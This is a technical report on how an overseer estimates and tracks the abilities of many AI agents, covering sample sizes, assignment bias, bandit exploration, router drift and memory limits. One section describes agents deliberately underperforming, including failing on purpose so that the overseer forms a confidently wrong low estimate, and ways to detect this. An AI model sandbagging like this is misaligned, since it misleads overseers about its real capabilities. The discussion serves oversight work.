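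A hidden weakness can be more costly. Suppose agent 4 succeeds at 90% of tasks in most domains but only 30% in database repair. With the same weight of 20, two failures in two repairs lower its database-repair entry from 0.90 to 18/22, or about 0.82. If a failed repair costs $10,000, that entry implies an expected loss of about $1,800 on the next repair, but the true expected loss is $7,000.

The overseer can reduce this problem by giving the pooled estimate less weight, but then its other entries become noisier. It can also keep the agent's own record next to the pooled estimate and look for large differences. An agent that succeeds half the time would succeed on three tasks in a row one time in eight by chance. Agent 12's three successes are therefore weak evidence, but they are a good reason to try it on another maritime task.

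A new agent that is much better than the others causes a similar problem. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods of predicting a model's score from 50 of its answers, across 19 benchmarks. When the new models resembled the reference models, a plain average of 50 random answers was off by 4.8 points, and a regression trained on the reference models was off by 2.9. When the weakest half of the models were the reference models and the strongest 30% were the new ones, the plain average was off by 4.6 points and the regression by 13.6. One method that used the predictions only to adjust the plain average was off by 4.0.

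An overseer with 20 agents also has few others to compare a new agent with. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) reports good predictions with 30 or more reference models, but its preferred method performed poorly with very few.

Pooling can also go wrong when two agents share a model but use different tools. Hardy and colleagues found that agent benchmarks ranked particular combinations of model and software with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. Reliability fell to between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the underlying models across other software. Testing each model on infinitely many similar tasks would have raised that reliability by less than 0.1. The overseer has to see a model use a different set of tools to know how it performs with them.

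### Choosing the best agent takes less data

An overseer that only wants to pick the best agent for a domain can ignore most differences among the others. Suppose one agent succeeds at 90% of the domain's tasks, another at 80% and the remaining 18 at 50%. To measure all 20 well enough to separate the top two, the overseer would need about 20 × 196 = 3,920 outputs. But about 17 outputs per agent are enough to tell 0.9 from 0.5. It could drop the 18 weak agents after 17 tasks each and spend the rest of its effort on the top two:

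18 × 17 + 2 × 196 = 698 outputs.

This is less than a fifth as many. The true number would be somewhat higher because the overseer makes many comparisons and could get any of them wrong. If either of the top two would do, the overseer could stop after about 340.

Statisticians call this problem best-arm identification, after the "arms" of slot machines with different payouts. Many algorithms for it repeatedly test the current favorite against its closest rival. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) uses such methods to rank language models, giving priority to models with variable results and close competitors. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combines such methods with low-rank completion.

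The number of outputs an overseer needs rises slowly as the accepted chance of a wrong choice falls. According to *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014), the average number of samples grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is that chance. Cutting it from 5% to 0.5% therefore takes less than twice as many samples. The number needed for a single search can vary widely, though. In *FIESTA* (2019), which searched for the best of several sentiment analysis models, searches with an accepted error of 5% took 282 evaluations on average but ranged from 28 to 1,392. With an accepted error of 20%, the average fell to 76, and the search still chose correctly 98% of the time.

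Only an orchestrator can make these savings, because a monitor has to wait for close rivals to receive enough work.

### Finding a rare failure takes more

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records in one task out of every 1,000. The overseer would need to see about 3,000 of that agent's outputs to have a 95% chance of observing at least one deletion. If the 3,000 outputs it sees are spread roughly evenly across 20 agents, it sees about 150 from this agent, and the chance falls to 14%. If the agent's directory entry is based on only five outputs, the chance is 0.5%.

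A clean record is therefore weak evidence about rare failures. If an agent has completed *n* tasks without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. For 150 tasks, this is 2%, or 20 times the true rate in the example.

Pooling can help if the agents share the cause of the failure. If all 20 are copies of one model with the same flaw, the overseer can treat the 3,000 outputs as coming from one agent, and its chance of seeing the failure rises to 95%. If only one agent has the flaw, pooling its outputs with those of the other 19 will make that agent look safer than it is.

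An overseer watching ordinary work will almost never see failures that are rarer still. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that a sample of *n* outputs will almost always contain no examples of a behavior much rarer than 1 in *n*, so the sample cannot distinguish a rare behavior from a vastly rarer one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that harmful outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion can still be certain to happen eventually when a model is used at large scale.

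Researchers can look for these failures more efficiently by steering the search toward them. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have a model write many partial answers, use signals from inside the model to judge which are heading toward the failure, and devote more of the remaining computation to those. They then correct for this choice when they estimate how often the failure would normally occur. An overseer could do this only if it could run the model and read its internal activity, which is a form of probing and requires far more access than seeing the outputs of everyday work.

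## Why the outputs an overseer sees are not a fair sample

The counts in the previous section require a fair sample of each agent's work, but in practice four things distort the sample the overseer sees. The orchestrator decides which tasks each agent gets, other parts of the system discard or repair failed drafts, providers change models without notice, and an agent may do less than it can. Collecting more outputs in the same way does not remove these distortions.

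### The orchestrator chooses the tasks

Suppose an overseer has never seen agent 12 work on maritime insurance. Agent 12 may know nothing about the subject, or it may never have had a chance to show what it knows.

If agent 12 has produced no outputs on maritime insurance, the monitor's conclusion about its ability should depend on how the orchestrator assigns work. Suppose 5 of the 20 agents can handle maritime insurance, and the orchestrator has assigned 10 such tasks. If it picks agents at random, any agent has a 60% chance of getting none of them, whether or not it is capable, so the lack of outputs isn't evidence either way. If it knows which five agents are capable and divides the tasks randomly among them, a capable agent has only an 11% chance of getting none. The chance that agent 12 is capable then falls from 25% to about 3%.

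But the orchestrator may have relied on the agents' cards. In that case, a monitor that has already read those cards would be counting the same claims twice.

Assignment also affects how hard an agent's tasks are. Suppose half of the firm's tax tasks are easy and half are hard. The orchestrator sends 80% of the hard ones to agent 7 and 80% of the easy ones to agent 12, and each agent gets the remaining 20% of the other kind. After 1,000 tasks, their successes might look like this:

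| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 7 | 95 of 100 | 280 of 400 | 375 of 500 (75%) |
| Agent 12 | 360 of 400 | 50 of 100 | 410 of 500 (82%) |

Agent 7 is better at both easy and hard tasks, but agent 12 has the better overall record. An overseer that can tell easy tasks from hard ones should compare the agents on each kind separately.

If it can't tell them apart, it can still correct the totals, provided that the orchestrator logged how likely it was to choose each agent for each task. The overseer divides each output by that probability. Agent 7's hard tasks then count 1/0.8 = 1.25 times each, and its easy tasks count 1/0.2 = 5 times each. Its corrected success rate is

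(95 × 5 + 280 × 1.25) / (100 × 5 + 400 × 1.25) = 825/1,000 = 82.5%.

The same calculation, which statisticians call inverse probability weighting, gives agent 12 a rate of 70%. These are the rates the agents would have if each had done all 1,000 tasks. The method does not work if the orchestrator never gives an agent hard tasks, because there are then no outputs on hard tasks to weight.

### A directory that confirms itself

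An orchestrator that assigns work by its directory also decides which entries get new evidence. Suppose agent A succeeds at 70% of tasks in some domain and agent B at 90%. The orchestrator knows neither rate, so it starts both estimates at 1/2. B gets the first task and happens to fail, which lowers its estimate to 1/3. The orchestrator always picks the agent with the higher estimate, so it gives the next task to A.

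B will get another task only if A's estimate falls below 1/3. After *s* successes and *f* failures, A's estimate is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2), which is below 1/3 once *f* is at least 2*s* + 2. The number *D* = *f* − 2*s* starts at 0, rises by 1 whenever A fails, and falls by 2 whenever A succeeds. B gets another task if *D* ever reaches 2.

Let *r* be the chance that D ever gets one step higher than it is now. With probability 0.3, A fails the next task and D rises immediately. With probability 0.7, A succeeds, and D then has to climb three steps, which has a chance of r³. So

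r = 0.3 + 0.7r³.

The relevant solution is r ≈ 0.324. The equation also has the solution r = 1, but D falls on average, so r must be less than 1. D has to climb two steps before B gets another task, so the chance that B ever gets one is r² ≈ 0.105. The orchestrator therefore stays with A for good in about 90% of runs. When B does get another task, it is usually because A failed its first two tasks.

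This figure is for an orchestrator that stays with A when the estimates are tied. If it chose B instead, D would need to climb only one step, and the orchestrator would stay with A for good in about 68% of runs.

The firm gets about 200 fewer successes in every 1,000 tasks by staying with A. Yet nothing in the directory looks wrong, because A's entry settles near its true value of 0.7 and B's entry of 1/3 is reasonable for an agent that has failed its only task. The mistake is to rely on B's entry as if it were based on as much evidence as A's.

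B can also go unused without having failed at anything. If A gets the first task, B gets one only if A's failures at some point outnumber its successes. The chance of this is 0.3/0.7 ≈ 43%, so in the other 57% of these runs the orchestrator never tries B. Singh and colleagues saw something similar in their simulated teams, where agents kept giving work to the experts they had already found.

Researchers who study learning call a related bias the hot stove effect. People keep trying options they overrate and so discover their mistake, but they avoid options they underrate and never find out. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the bias remains even if learners keep trying the less favored option but do so less often. In his example, an animal searching for one kind of plant incidentally finds some of another. Incidental exposure therefore reduces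 the bias but does not remove it.

Suppose every agent succeeds at 70% of tasks and starts with two tasks. Agents that succeed at both get 10 more, and the others get only one more. The agents' recorded success rates average about 63%, below the true 70%, because one more task does little to correct an unlucky start, while the agents that started luckily get enough tasks to largely correct their records.

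This bias affects plain averages. Denrell also showed that learners who start with the right prior and update it correctly have no bias on average. An overseer that does both will therefore not underrate its agents as a group, but it can still be badly wrong about agent B.

### Giving some work to uncertain agents

Statisticians have studied this problem, now called the multi-armed bandit problem, since the 1930s. The remedy is to give some tasks to agents whose entries are uncertain, even when other agents have higher estimates. The orchestrator could send, say, 5% of tasks to agents picked at random, but it would then keep testing agents already shown to be bad.

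Thompson sampling, first proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, avoids most of this waste. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, describe how it works when each attempt either succeeds or fails. For each new task, the orchestrator would:

1. Draw a random success rate for each agent from the Beta distribution in its entry.
2. Give the task to the agent with the highest draw.
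3. Judge the result and add one to that agent's count of successes or failures.

The draws for an agent with a long record stay close to its estimate, while the draws for an agent with a short record vary widely and are sometimes the highest. Suppose A has 7 successes and 3 failures, or Beta(8,4), and B has one failure, or Beta(1,2). B's draw will be higher about 13% of the time. If B then gets a task and succeeds, its chance of getting the next one rises to about 27%. If A reached 70 successes and 30 failures while B still had only its one failure, B would still have about a 9% chance of getting each new task.

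Russo and colleagues give an example with three options. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 attempts, the second in 400 of 1,000, and the third in 2 of 5. Thompson sampling picks the first 82% of the time, the third 18% of the time and the second almost never. The second and third have similar estimated success rates, but only the third has a realistic chance of being the best.

Exploration can lead to more errors because the agent being tried may well be worse. Suppose the orchestrator estimates that A has a 0.7 chance of getting a tax filing right and B has a 1/3 chance. If an error would cost $10,000, giving the filing to B raises the expected loss by about $3,700. If an error would cost only $200, the increase is about $73. Exploring on low-stakes tasks therefore makes sense, although these may also be easier and so less informative. Alternatively, both agents could prepare the filing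 and the firm could use only A's version, which takes extra computation but adds no risk.

Over time, an orchestrator that explores well loses much less than one that gets stuck. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) note in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* that with the best methods, the total loss from choosing worse options grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks. If the number of tasks rises from 1,000 to 10,000, that loss grows by about a third, while the loss for an orchestrator stuck with agent A grows tenfold.

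Their own result concerns people who share what they learn but care only about their own outcomes. Each person makes several attempts and so has some reason to explore early on. The group can still abandon the better option permanently, and in their two-option model this has some chance of happening in every case. Several orchestrators that share a directory could have the same problem if each aims only to finish its own job.

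In some cases, always picking the option that looks best works well because the tasks are varied enough, as in earlier work cited by Banihashem and colleagues. Different tasks favor different agents, so most agents get some work, and an overseer that pools evidence across domains can learn from their outputs. This helps less with an isolated skill, like agent 12's knowledge of maritime insurance in the earlier example.

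An orchestrator that is a language model may not explore enough unless its software forces it to. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) names always picking the option that looks best as one of three common failures of language models in bandit problems. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that training models on such problems improved their overall results but made them more likely to permanently stop choosing the best option.

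A monitor that doesn't assign tasks cannot use Thompson sampling, because its second step is an assignment. It can tell its operators which entries have little evidence behind them and ask for more varied assignments. It can also look for events that vary the assignments by accident. For example, if agent A is offline 5% of the time for reasons unrelated to the work, the tasks B gets during those hours are close to a fair sample.

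### Routers that see only the chosen model's result

Companies have a similar problem when they use a router, a program that sends each request to one of several language models. Many routers learn from complete data, in which every model has answered every request. Once in use, though, a router receives only the answer from the model it chose.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, trained a router called BaRP that saw only the chosen model's score and cost. They compared it with two routers trained on complete data and with always using the largest model:

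| Method | Average score on five familiar tasks | Average score on three new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| BaRP | 73.6% | 66.1% |
| Largest model | 70.9% | 64.5% |
| GraphRouter (complete data) | 65.4% | 52.5% |
| RouterDC (complete data) | 63.7% | 44.6% |

The three routers also have different designs, so this does not mean that routers learn better from less information. BaRP had another advantage that an overseer would lack. It went through its training requests 100 times and chose models partly at random, so it could see several models' results for the same request. After training, it always picks its top choice.

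*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies routers that can check only some of their results. Its mathematical guarantees suggest that with 20 models, a router that sees only the chosen model's result needs about 20 times as many checks as one that sees every model's result. Each of those checks reveals one result instead of 20, so both routers would see about the same total number of results.

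*Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) fills in the missing results with predictions based on earlier data. Like other kinds of pooling, this is likely to work worst for unusual agents.

A new model has no record, so some routers are set up to try it anyway. In *ParetoBandit*, Taberner-Miller (2026) added a fourth model to a router and gave it 20 requests regardless of its estimate. After that, the router chose models by their estimated quality, uncertainty and cost. When the new model was good and cheap, the router adopted it in all 80 simulated runs, within about 142 requests. When the new model was bad, the router rejected it every time. Exploration took only about 1% of requests in that phase. A directory with separate entries for 30 domains would need more exploration, since 20 tasks per domain would come to 600 for each new agent.

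### Drafts that nobody sees

Even when an agent gets a fair mix of tasks, the overseer may see only its better attempts. Suppose agent 5 writes a correct program in 60% of its drafts. It writes three independent drafts, tests them and submits one that passes. If the tests are perfect, it submits a correct program 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94% of the time. Agent 6 gets 40% of its drafts right but writes five, so it succeeds 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92% of the time. An overseer that receives only the final programs would rate the two agents almost equally.

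If the agents always work this way, 94% and 92% are the right entries for assigning programming tasks. But they would be misleading for tasks that allow only one attempt, such as sending an email to a customer.

Some systems also replace one agent's failed answers with another's. Taberner-Miller describes a router called FrugalGPT that tries the cheapest model first and stops as soon as an answer passes a quality threshold. Suppose the cheap model is right 60% of the time, and the quality check passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Then 57% of the model's answers are right and pass, while 8% are wrong and pass. An overseer that sees only the 65% that pass will find that about 88% of them (57/65) are right, and will overrate the model.

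The more expensive model has the opposite problem. It gets only the tasks on which the cheap model's answer failed the check, and these are probably harder than average. If the overseer ignores this, it will underrate the expensive model.

The overseer can correct the cheap model's entry without reading the rejected answers, as long as it knows how many there were and how reliable the check is. If *p* is the model's true success rate, then

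0.95p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.65,

which gives p = 0.60. The system's logs therefore need to record rejected attempts as well as final answers.

Filters can also make agents look worse than they are. A monitor that reads only the outputs customers complained about will see mostly failures, even from an excellent agent. To judge the agent fairly, it also needs a count of the outputs that drew no complaint, though some of those will have errors too.

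### Changes behind the same name

An accurate entry can go out of date when the agent changes. A provider may fine-tune the model, compress it to save money or change its standing instructions without changing the model's name.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked for such changes in 189 model services from 10 providers (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). Every hour for more than four months, they sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave for the first token of its reply. They flagged a change when these probabilities shifted sharply, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 services, or about 0.86 per service per year. At that rate, if the firm's 20 agents each used a separate service, the overseer should expect about 17 changes a year.

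The rates varied a lot between providers, and the researchers found no changes on OpenAI's 19 services. They could not confirm what had changed. A shift in the probabilities might come from new hardware or software and have little effect on the quality of answers. But the method would cost about $0.14 per service per year at GPT-4.1 prices, so an overseer could use it to decide which agents to test again. It works only for services that return these probabilities. These made up 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models.

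An overseer that cannot detect changes directly can give older outputs less weight. Suppose the newest output has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81 and so on. However long the record gets, the weights add up to at most

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10,

and their squares add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26. The effective number of observations is the number of equally weighted ones that would give an equally precise average. To find it, the overseer divides the square of the first sum by the second:

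10² / 5.26 ≈ 19.

*Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) gives the general formula as (2 − η)/η, where η is one minus the discount factor, or 0.1 here. Other work, such as *Adaptive Benign Overfitting (ABO)* (2026), uses the total weight, which is 10 here, to describe how long the memory lasts. An overseer that adds discounted successes and failures to a Beta distribution will also get a range based on this total weight, and that range is wider than the precision of the average requires.

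A cap of 19 is a serious limit, because telling a success rate of 0.9 from one of 0.6 takes about 29 outputs from each agent. An overseer that discounts this heavily can never reach that standard, no matter how many outputs it sees. Weaker discounting allows more precise entries but makes the overseer slower to notice a change:

| Discount per output | Effective observations, at most | New outputs needed to outweigh the old ones |
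|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 19 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 69 |

*Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) describes the same tradeoff for routers that use only recent data. A short window of data follows changes closely but requires more checks, while a long one gives steadier estimates but keeps outdated results.

Discounting by output also has no effect on an agent that gets no work. If the orchestrator stopped using agent 9 a year ago, the agent's latest output still has a weight of 1. One solution is to discount every agent's counts each time any agent does a task, as *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (2017) does in a version of Thompson sampling. An unused agent's entry then becomes more uncertain, which makes the orchestrator more likely to try it again. With a discount of 0.9 per task, agent B's estimate after its one failure would rise from 0.33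 to 0.47 over the next 20 tasks. *Ballad* (2026) describes a stricter rule that forces a router to retry any model it has not used within a set number of rounds.

Even with such measures, a router can be slow to return to a model that has recovered. Taberner-Miller simulated a hidden drop of about 18% in the quality of one model, Mistral-Large. The router discounted old results and became more uncertain about models it had not used recently. With a moderate budget, it reduced Mistral-Large's share of requests from 71% to 50%. After another 608 requests, Taberner-Miller restored the model's original quality, but its share rose only to 54% over the next 608.

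### Agents that perform below their ability

An agent may also do worse than it could. Its instructions might limit how much effort it spends, or its training might have taught it to hold back on certain subjects. It might also fail on purpose because that helps it reach some other goal.

An agent that succeeds at a task without special help or luck is able to do it, but an agent that fails may be able to do it too. An agent's success rate, after allowing for help and luck, is therefore a lower bound on its ability. For example, an agent that succeeds at 60% of database repairs may be doing its best, or it may be able to do 90% of them and be holding back on a third of the repairs (0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6). After seeing another 1,000 repairs, the overseer could estimate the success rate more precisely but still would not know which explanation is right.

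For assigning work, 60% is still the right entry as long as the agent keeps behaving the same way. But if the overseer wants to know how much damage the agent could do with access to a customer database, it should treat 60% as a minimum.

An agent that fails easy tasks much more often than its results on harder ones predict may be holding back. Under the Rasch model from the previous section, an agent with an ability of 1 should succeed at about half of repairs with a difficulty of 1 and 95% of those with a difficulty of −2. If it succeeds at half of the harder repairs but fails 5 of 10 easy ones, the chance of at least that many easy failures under the model is about 1 in 20,000. The failures could also have another cause, such as a missing tool that only the easy repairs require. An agent that held back more often on hard tasks than on easy ones would not produce this pattern.

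Withholding can also affect which tasks an agent gets. In the example of agents A and B, one unlucky failure made the orchestrator abandon B in about 90% of runs. A deliberate failure would have the same effect, and would leave the overseer with only one output to examine. Thompson sampling would give B more tasks, but if B deliberately failed those too, the overseer would become more confident in an estimate far below B's real ability.

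## Limits of memory and attention in the overseer

So far, this report has assumed that the overseer reads every output that reaches it and remembers every result. In practice, it may not be able to read them all, it may lose some of what it has read, and it may fail to find the right record when it has to assign a task. These limits have different remedies. A bigger database, for example, doesn't help with outputs that the overseer never read.

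### Choosing what to read

Suppose each of the 3,000 outputs in the running example is 2,000 tokens long, and the full log of the work behind it is 20,000. With a budget of 6 million tokens, the overseer can read all 3,000 outputs or 300 full logs. Chen and colleagues found that the logs make it easier to tell which agent caused a failure, but an overseer that reads only logs sees just 10% of the work.

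This hurts rare domains most. A domain with 1% of the traffic gets about 3 of the 300 outputs that the overseer reads, or 0.15 per agent. The chance that a particular agent's entry there is empty is

(1 − 1/2,000)^300 ≈ 86%.

About 17 of the 20 agents would have no record in that domain, compared with four or five if the overseer read everything. The agents would have to produce about 580,000 outputs in total for the overseer to read an average of 29 per agent in that domain.

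This assumes that the overseer picks outputs at random. If the log lists each task's domain, the overseer can instead read all 30 outputs from the rare domain, which takes a tenth of its 300 reads and brings the average back to 1.5 per agent. It can still read about 9% of the outputs from the other domains, down from 10%. Choosing by domain doesn't bias the success rates, because the choice doesn't depend on how the work turned out.

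Gutnik and Kaminka (2006), in *Experiments in Selective Overhearing of Hierarchical Organizations*, studied a similar problem when they asked which agents a monitor should listen to if it cannot listen to all of them. They simulated 50 agents in a seven-level hierarchy, with few agents at the top and many at the bottom. Each conversation had a value between 1 and 199 that depended on its topic and on the agent's role in it, and conversations near the top tended to be worth more. Each listener followed one agent at a time, heard all of that agent's conversations, and could switch to another agent without penalty. A strategy's score was the total value its listeners heard, as a percentage of the most that the same number of listeners could have heard with perfect hindsight.

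| Whom the listeners follow | Result |
|---|---|
| Random agents, fixed at the start | At most 40% of the optimum unless agents talk a lot |
| The highest-ranking agents, fixed | At most 70% of the optimum unless agents talk a lot |
| Random agents, replaced when they fall silent | Better than fixed high-ranking agents when there is little talk |
| The highest-ranking agents now talking | Best when there is little talk or a great deal |
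| The agents in the most conversations | Best in between |

The fixed strategies did badly because listeners wasted time on silent agents. Of the last two strategies, following the highest-ranking agents was better when there was little talk, because nobody had many conversations at once and theirs were the most valuable. As talk increased, following the busiest agents became better, because low-ranking agents had so many conversations at once that their volume outweighed their low value. Once the high-ranking agents became busy too, following them was best again. When conversations at the top were worth eight times as much as those at the bottom, instead of three times, following rank was better at every level of talk.

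An overseer building a directory should read more from agents it knows little about, even though these may be neither important nor busy, rather than copy either of the winning strategies directly. In the simulation, the hundredth conversation heard from an agent counted as much as the first, but in a directory each new output adds less. The first output for an empty entry, Beta(1,1), reduces the entry's variance by about 0.028 on average. For an entry that already has 80 successes in 100 tasks, one more output reduces it by about 0.000015, roughly 1,800 times less.

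In a follow-up, *From Centralized to Distributed Selective Overhearing* (2006), Gutnik and Kaminka had some listeners choose which agents to overhear by rank and others by volume of communication, which beat either strategy alone. They then removed the listeners' advantages one at a time. Pooling memories of past conversations hardly mattered. Keeping two listeners from overhearing the same agent mattered when there were many listeners, but preventing only some of the overlaps was often enough. The largest losses came when listeners no longer knew where and when conversations were taking place. An overseer that can't read everything should therefore at least get a complete list of which agent did which task and when. Such a list takes up few tokens, and the overseer can use it to decide what to read.

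### What people remember about a partner

The overseer has to remember what it learns about each agent. Ülker and Bodemer (2026), in *Remembering others’ knowledge*, studied how well people do this. They told 168 participants that they would prepare for a geography test with a partner, Alex, who was in fact fictitious. A third of the participants read that Alex was an expert with a geography degree who had scored 18 out of 20 on a test, a third that Alex was an intermediate student who had scored 10, and a third that Alex was a novice who had scored 4.

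Participants then studied tables that listed Alex's knowledge of 60 countries as high, medium or low. The expert had 30 high, 20 medium and 10 low ratings, the novice had the reverse, and the intermediate partner had 20 of each. After doing 30 arithmetic problems to clear their minds, participants saw those 60 countries mixed with 30 new ones. For each country, they said whether Alex's knowledge was high, medium or low, or whether the country was new. They had to guess if they could not remember.

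A correct answer might be a memory or a lucky guess, so Ülker and Bodemer fitted a model that separates the two. If *D* is the chance of recognizing a country from the tables and *d* is the chance of then remembering Alex's level, the chance of a correct answer is

D × d + D × (1 − d) × G₁ + (1 − D) × G₂,

where G₁ and G₂ are the chances of guessing correctly for countries the participant does and does not recognize. For the expert's high-knowledge countries, the estimates give

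0.28 × 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.28 × 0.38 + 0.72 × 0.34 ≈ 0.48.

Only the first term, about 0.20, is memory of the level. For the novice's high-knowledge countries, participants were right almost equally often, about 47% of the time, but memory contributed 0.35. They did well on the expert's high-knowledge countries largely because "high" is a good guess for an expert.

The model's estimates of *d*, the chance of remembering the level of a country that the participant recognized, were:

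| Partner | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Intermediate | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Novice | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

Participants remembered high and low levels of knowledge better than medium ones, except that they did not reliably remember the novice's high levels better. They remembered the expert's strengths and weaknesses about equally well, and the novice's weaknesses better than the novice's strengths. Ülker and Bodemer had expected them to remember surprises best, such as a country the expert knew little about. The researchers suggest that people remember what they expect to use. You can ask a partner about a topic they know well and explain one they know little about, but a medium level gives you no clear reason to do either. People may also not plan to ask a novice anything.

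When participants did not recognize a country and guessed either high or low, they followed the label too closely. They guessed "high" 82% of the time for the expert and 8% of the time for the novice, but the true shares of high ratings among the high and low ratings were 75% and 25%. This bias disappeared when participants recognized a country but had forgotten the level. Their guesses for the expert then did not differ reliably from the true share, and they guessed "high" for the novice 51% of the time, about twice the true share.

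Participants also misjudged their own memory. They believed they had remembered the novice's strengths better than the weaknesses, when the opposite was true.

Agent 12 from the earlier example is mediocre in most domains but excellent at maritime insurance. A human overseer with these habits would tend to forget the one strength that makes the agent worth having. If the overseer forgot having seen any of its maritime work, they would probably guess that it was bad at such work.

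Participants saw Alex's levels stated in words and colors, so the experiment tested memory and not the ability to infer knowledge from someone's work. People who had to judge Alex's answers would make further mistakes. Participants were also tested only minutes later, on one partner. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, participants learned about an expert and a novice together and remembered the strengths and weaknesses of both equally well, so the pattern may differ for someone supervising 20 agents.

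### What running summaries lose

Software can store every result exactly, but a language-model overseer may keep its knowledge of the agents only as text in its context window. Even 3,000 short answers come to 6 million tokens, six times what a million-token window can hold. When the window fills, agent software usually has a model summarize the history and continues from the summary, a process developers call compaction. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, anything the summary leaves out never reaches the model in later steps.

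*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) tested four models and found that the length of their summaries hardly depended on the length of the input. If a summary is always about 2,000 tokens, a history of 60,000 tokens shrinks by a factor of 30 and one of 600,000 by a factor of 300. An overseer that relies on such summaries therefore keeps less of each observation as it sees more of its agents.

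*Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that prose summaries erase the record of where a conclusion came from, and that what they keep depends on what the summarizing model rates as important at the time. Suppose agent 3 tries to repair a database and fails twice, agent 9 finds the fault, and agent 3 then applies the fix. A summary might say only that the team repaired the database. The overseer can continue the job with that summary, but its directory of who knows what loses agent 3's two failures and agent 9's success.

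A summary can also contain things that never happened. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined a widely used method for writing structured summaries and found that 67.7% of the unfinished work listed in them had no source in the agent's tool outputs. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the failure came from an action that followed a specific entry in the summary. The paper proposes checking each entry for evidence and deleting those without any. An overseer could apply the same rule to its directory, keeping a claim such as "agent 9 is unreliable" only if it points to particular outputs.

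Other research from late 2026 is more encouraging about compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested two models with million-token context windows on long tasks. Their performance hardly changed whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens, and no method consistently beat letting the model write its own summary. *You don't need long context* (2026) found that leading models lose little or no accuracy when frequent compaction keeps their contexts short.

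These results are good evidence that summaries preserve what an agent needs to finish its task. They are much weaker evidence that summaries preserve a directory of who knows what. Finishing a task rarely requires a record of which colleagues were right, so an agent could lose that record entirely and still get full marks.

Some systems are designed to track expertise in their summaries. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* describes CoThinker, in which several agents work on the same problem over a few rounds. After each round, a model rewrites a shared memory that summarizes what the agents agree on, signs of which agent is good at what, and open questions. Each agent reads this memory and a few of the other agents' latest messages instead of the whole discussion.

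The researchers switched the shared memory on and off for part of a mathematics benchmark:

| Model | Score with shared memory | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 81.87 | 76.41 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 55.97 | 62.36 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 57.15 | 58.37 |

The memory helped one model and hurt the other two, though the loss for GPT-OSS-20B was small. The researchers found from the outputs that the GPT models often refused to give their step-by-step reasoning, which left little for the memory to condense. An overseer that receives only final answers could have the same problem. The experiment also did not test the notes about expertise separately from the rest of the memory, so we don't know from it whether those notes were useful.

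### Finding the right record

An overseer can avoid most of these losses by storing the original outputs and searching them when needed, but the search may miss the relevant case. Suppose the overseer is about to give agent 4 a database migration. The overseer's records include a note that agent 4 once deleted a table while "tidying the schema," but a search for "migration" might not find it.

*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on simulated workplace group chats, where many people talk about overlapping subjects. The best system answered 46.0% of the questions correctly. Plain keyword search over the raw messages answered 43.2% and beat four of the five systems built to give agents a memory. One of these four, Mem0, scored 25.7%. On questions about decisions that had since changed, no system scored above about 27%, which is worrying for a directory that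 has to keep up with changes in its agents.

The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that an ordinary search-based system had failed to answer. The memory systems also used a small, older model to process the messages. The pattern of failures is more informative than the totals. Depending on the system, the search results lacked the right message for 41% to 79% of questions, while the answering model had the right message and still answered incorrectly for only 7% to 24%. Yang and colleagues conclude that memory systems discard the structure of the conversation and the identity of the speakers when they store messages.

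One remedy is to keep both the original messages and the conclusions drawn from them. *SpeakerMem-R1* (Zheng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) stores each message word for word with its speaker's name, and builds profiles of people in which every entry links to the messages that support it. Each entry also records who provided the information and whom it is about, which matters when the overseer overhears one agent's opinion of another. If agent 5 reports that agent 12 misread an insurance policy, the information comes from agent 5 but the mistake belongs in agent 12's profile.

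With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this system scored 47.9% on the questions from Yang and colleagues, compared with 44.6% for keyword search, but with GPT-5.6-luna it scored 42.7%, compared with 46.2% for keyword search. On a different set of chats, short enough to fit in the context window, giving the model the entire history worked about as well as the memory system with DeepSeek-V4-Flash (69.4% against 69.2%) and better with GPT-5.6-luna (71.3% against 64.4%).

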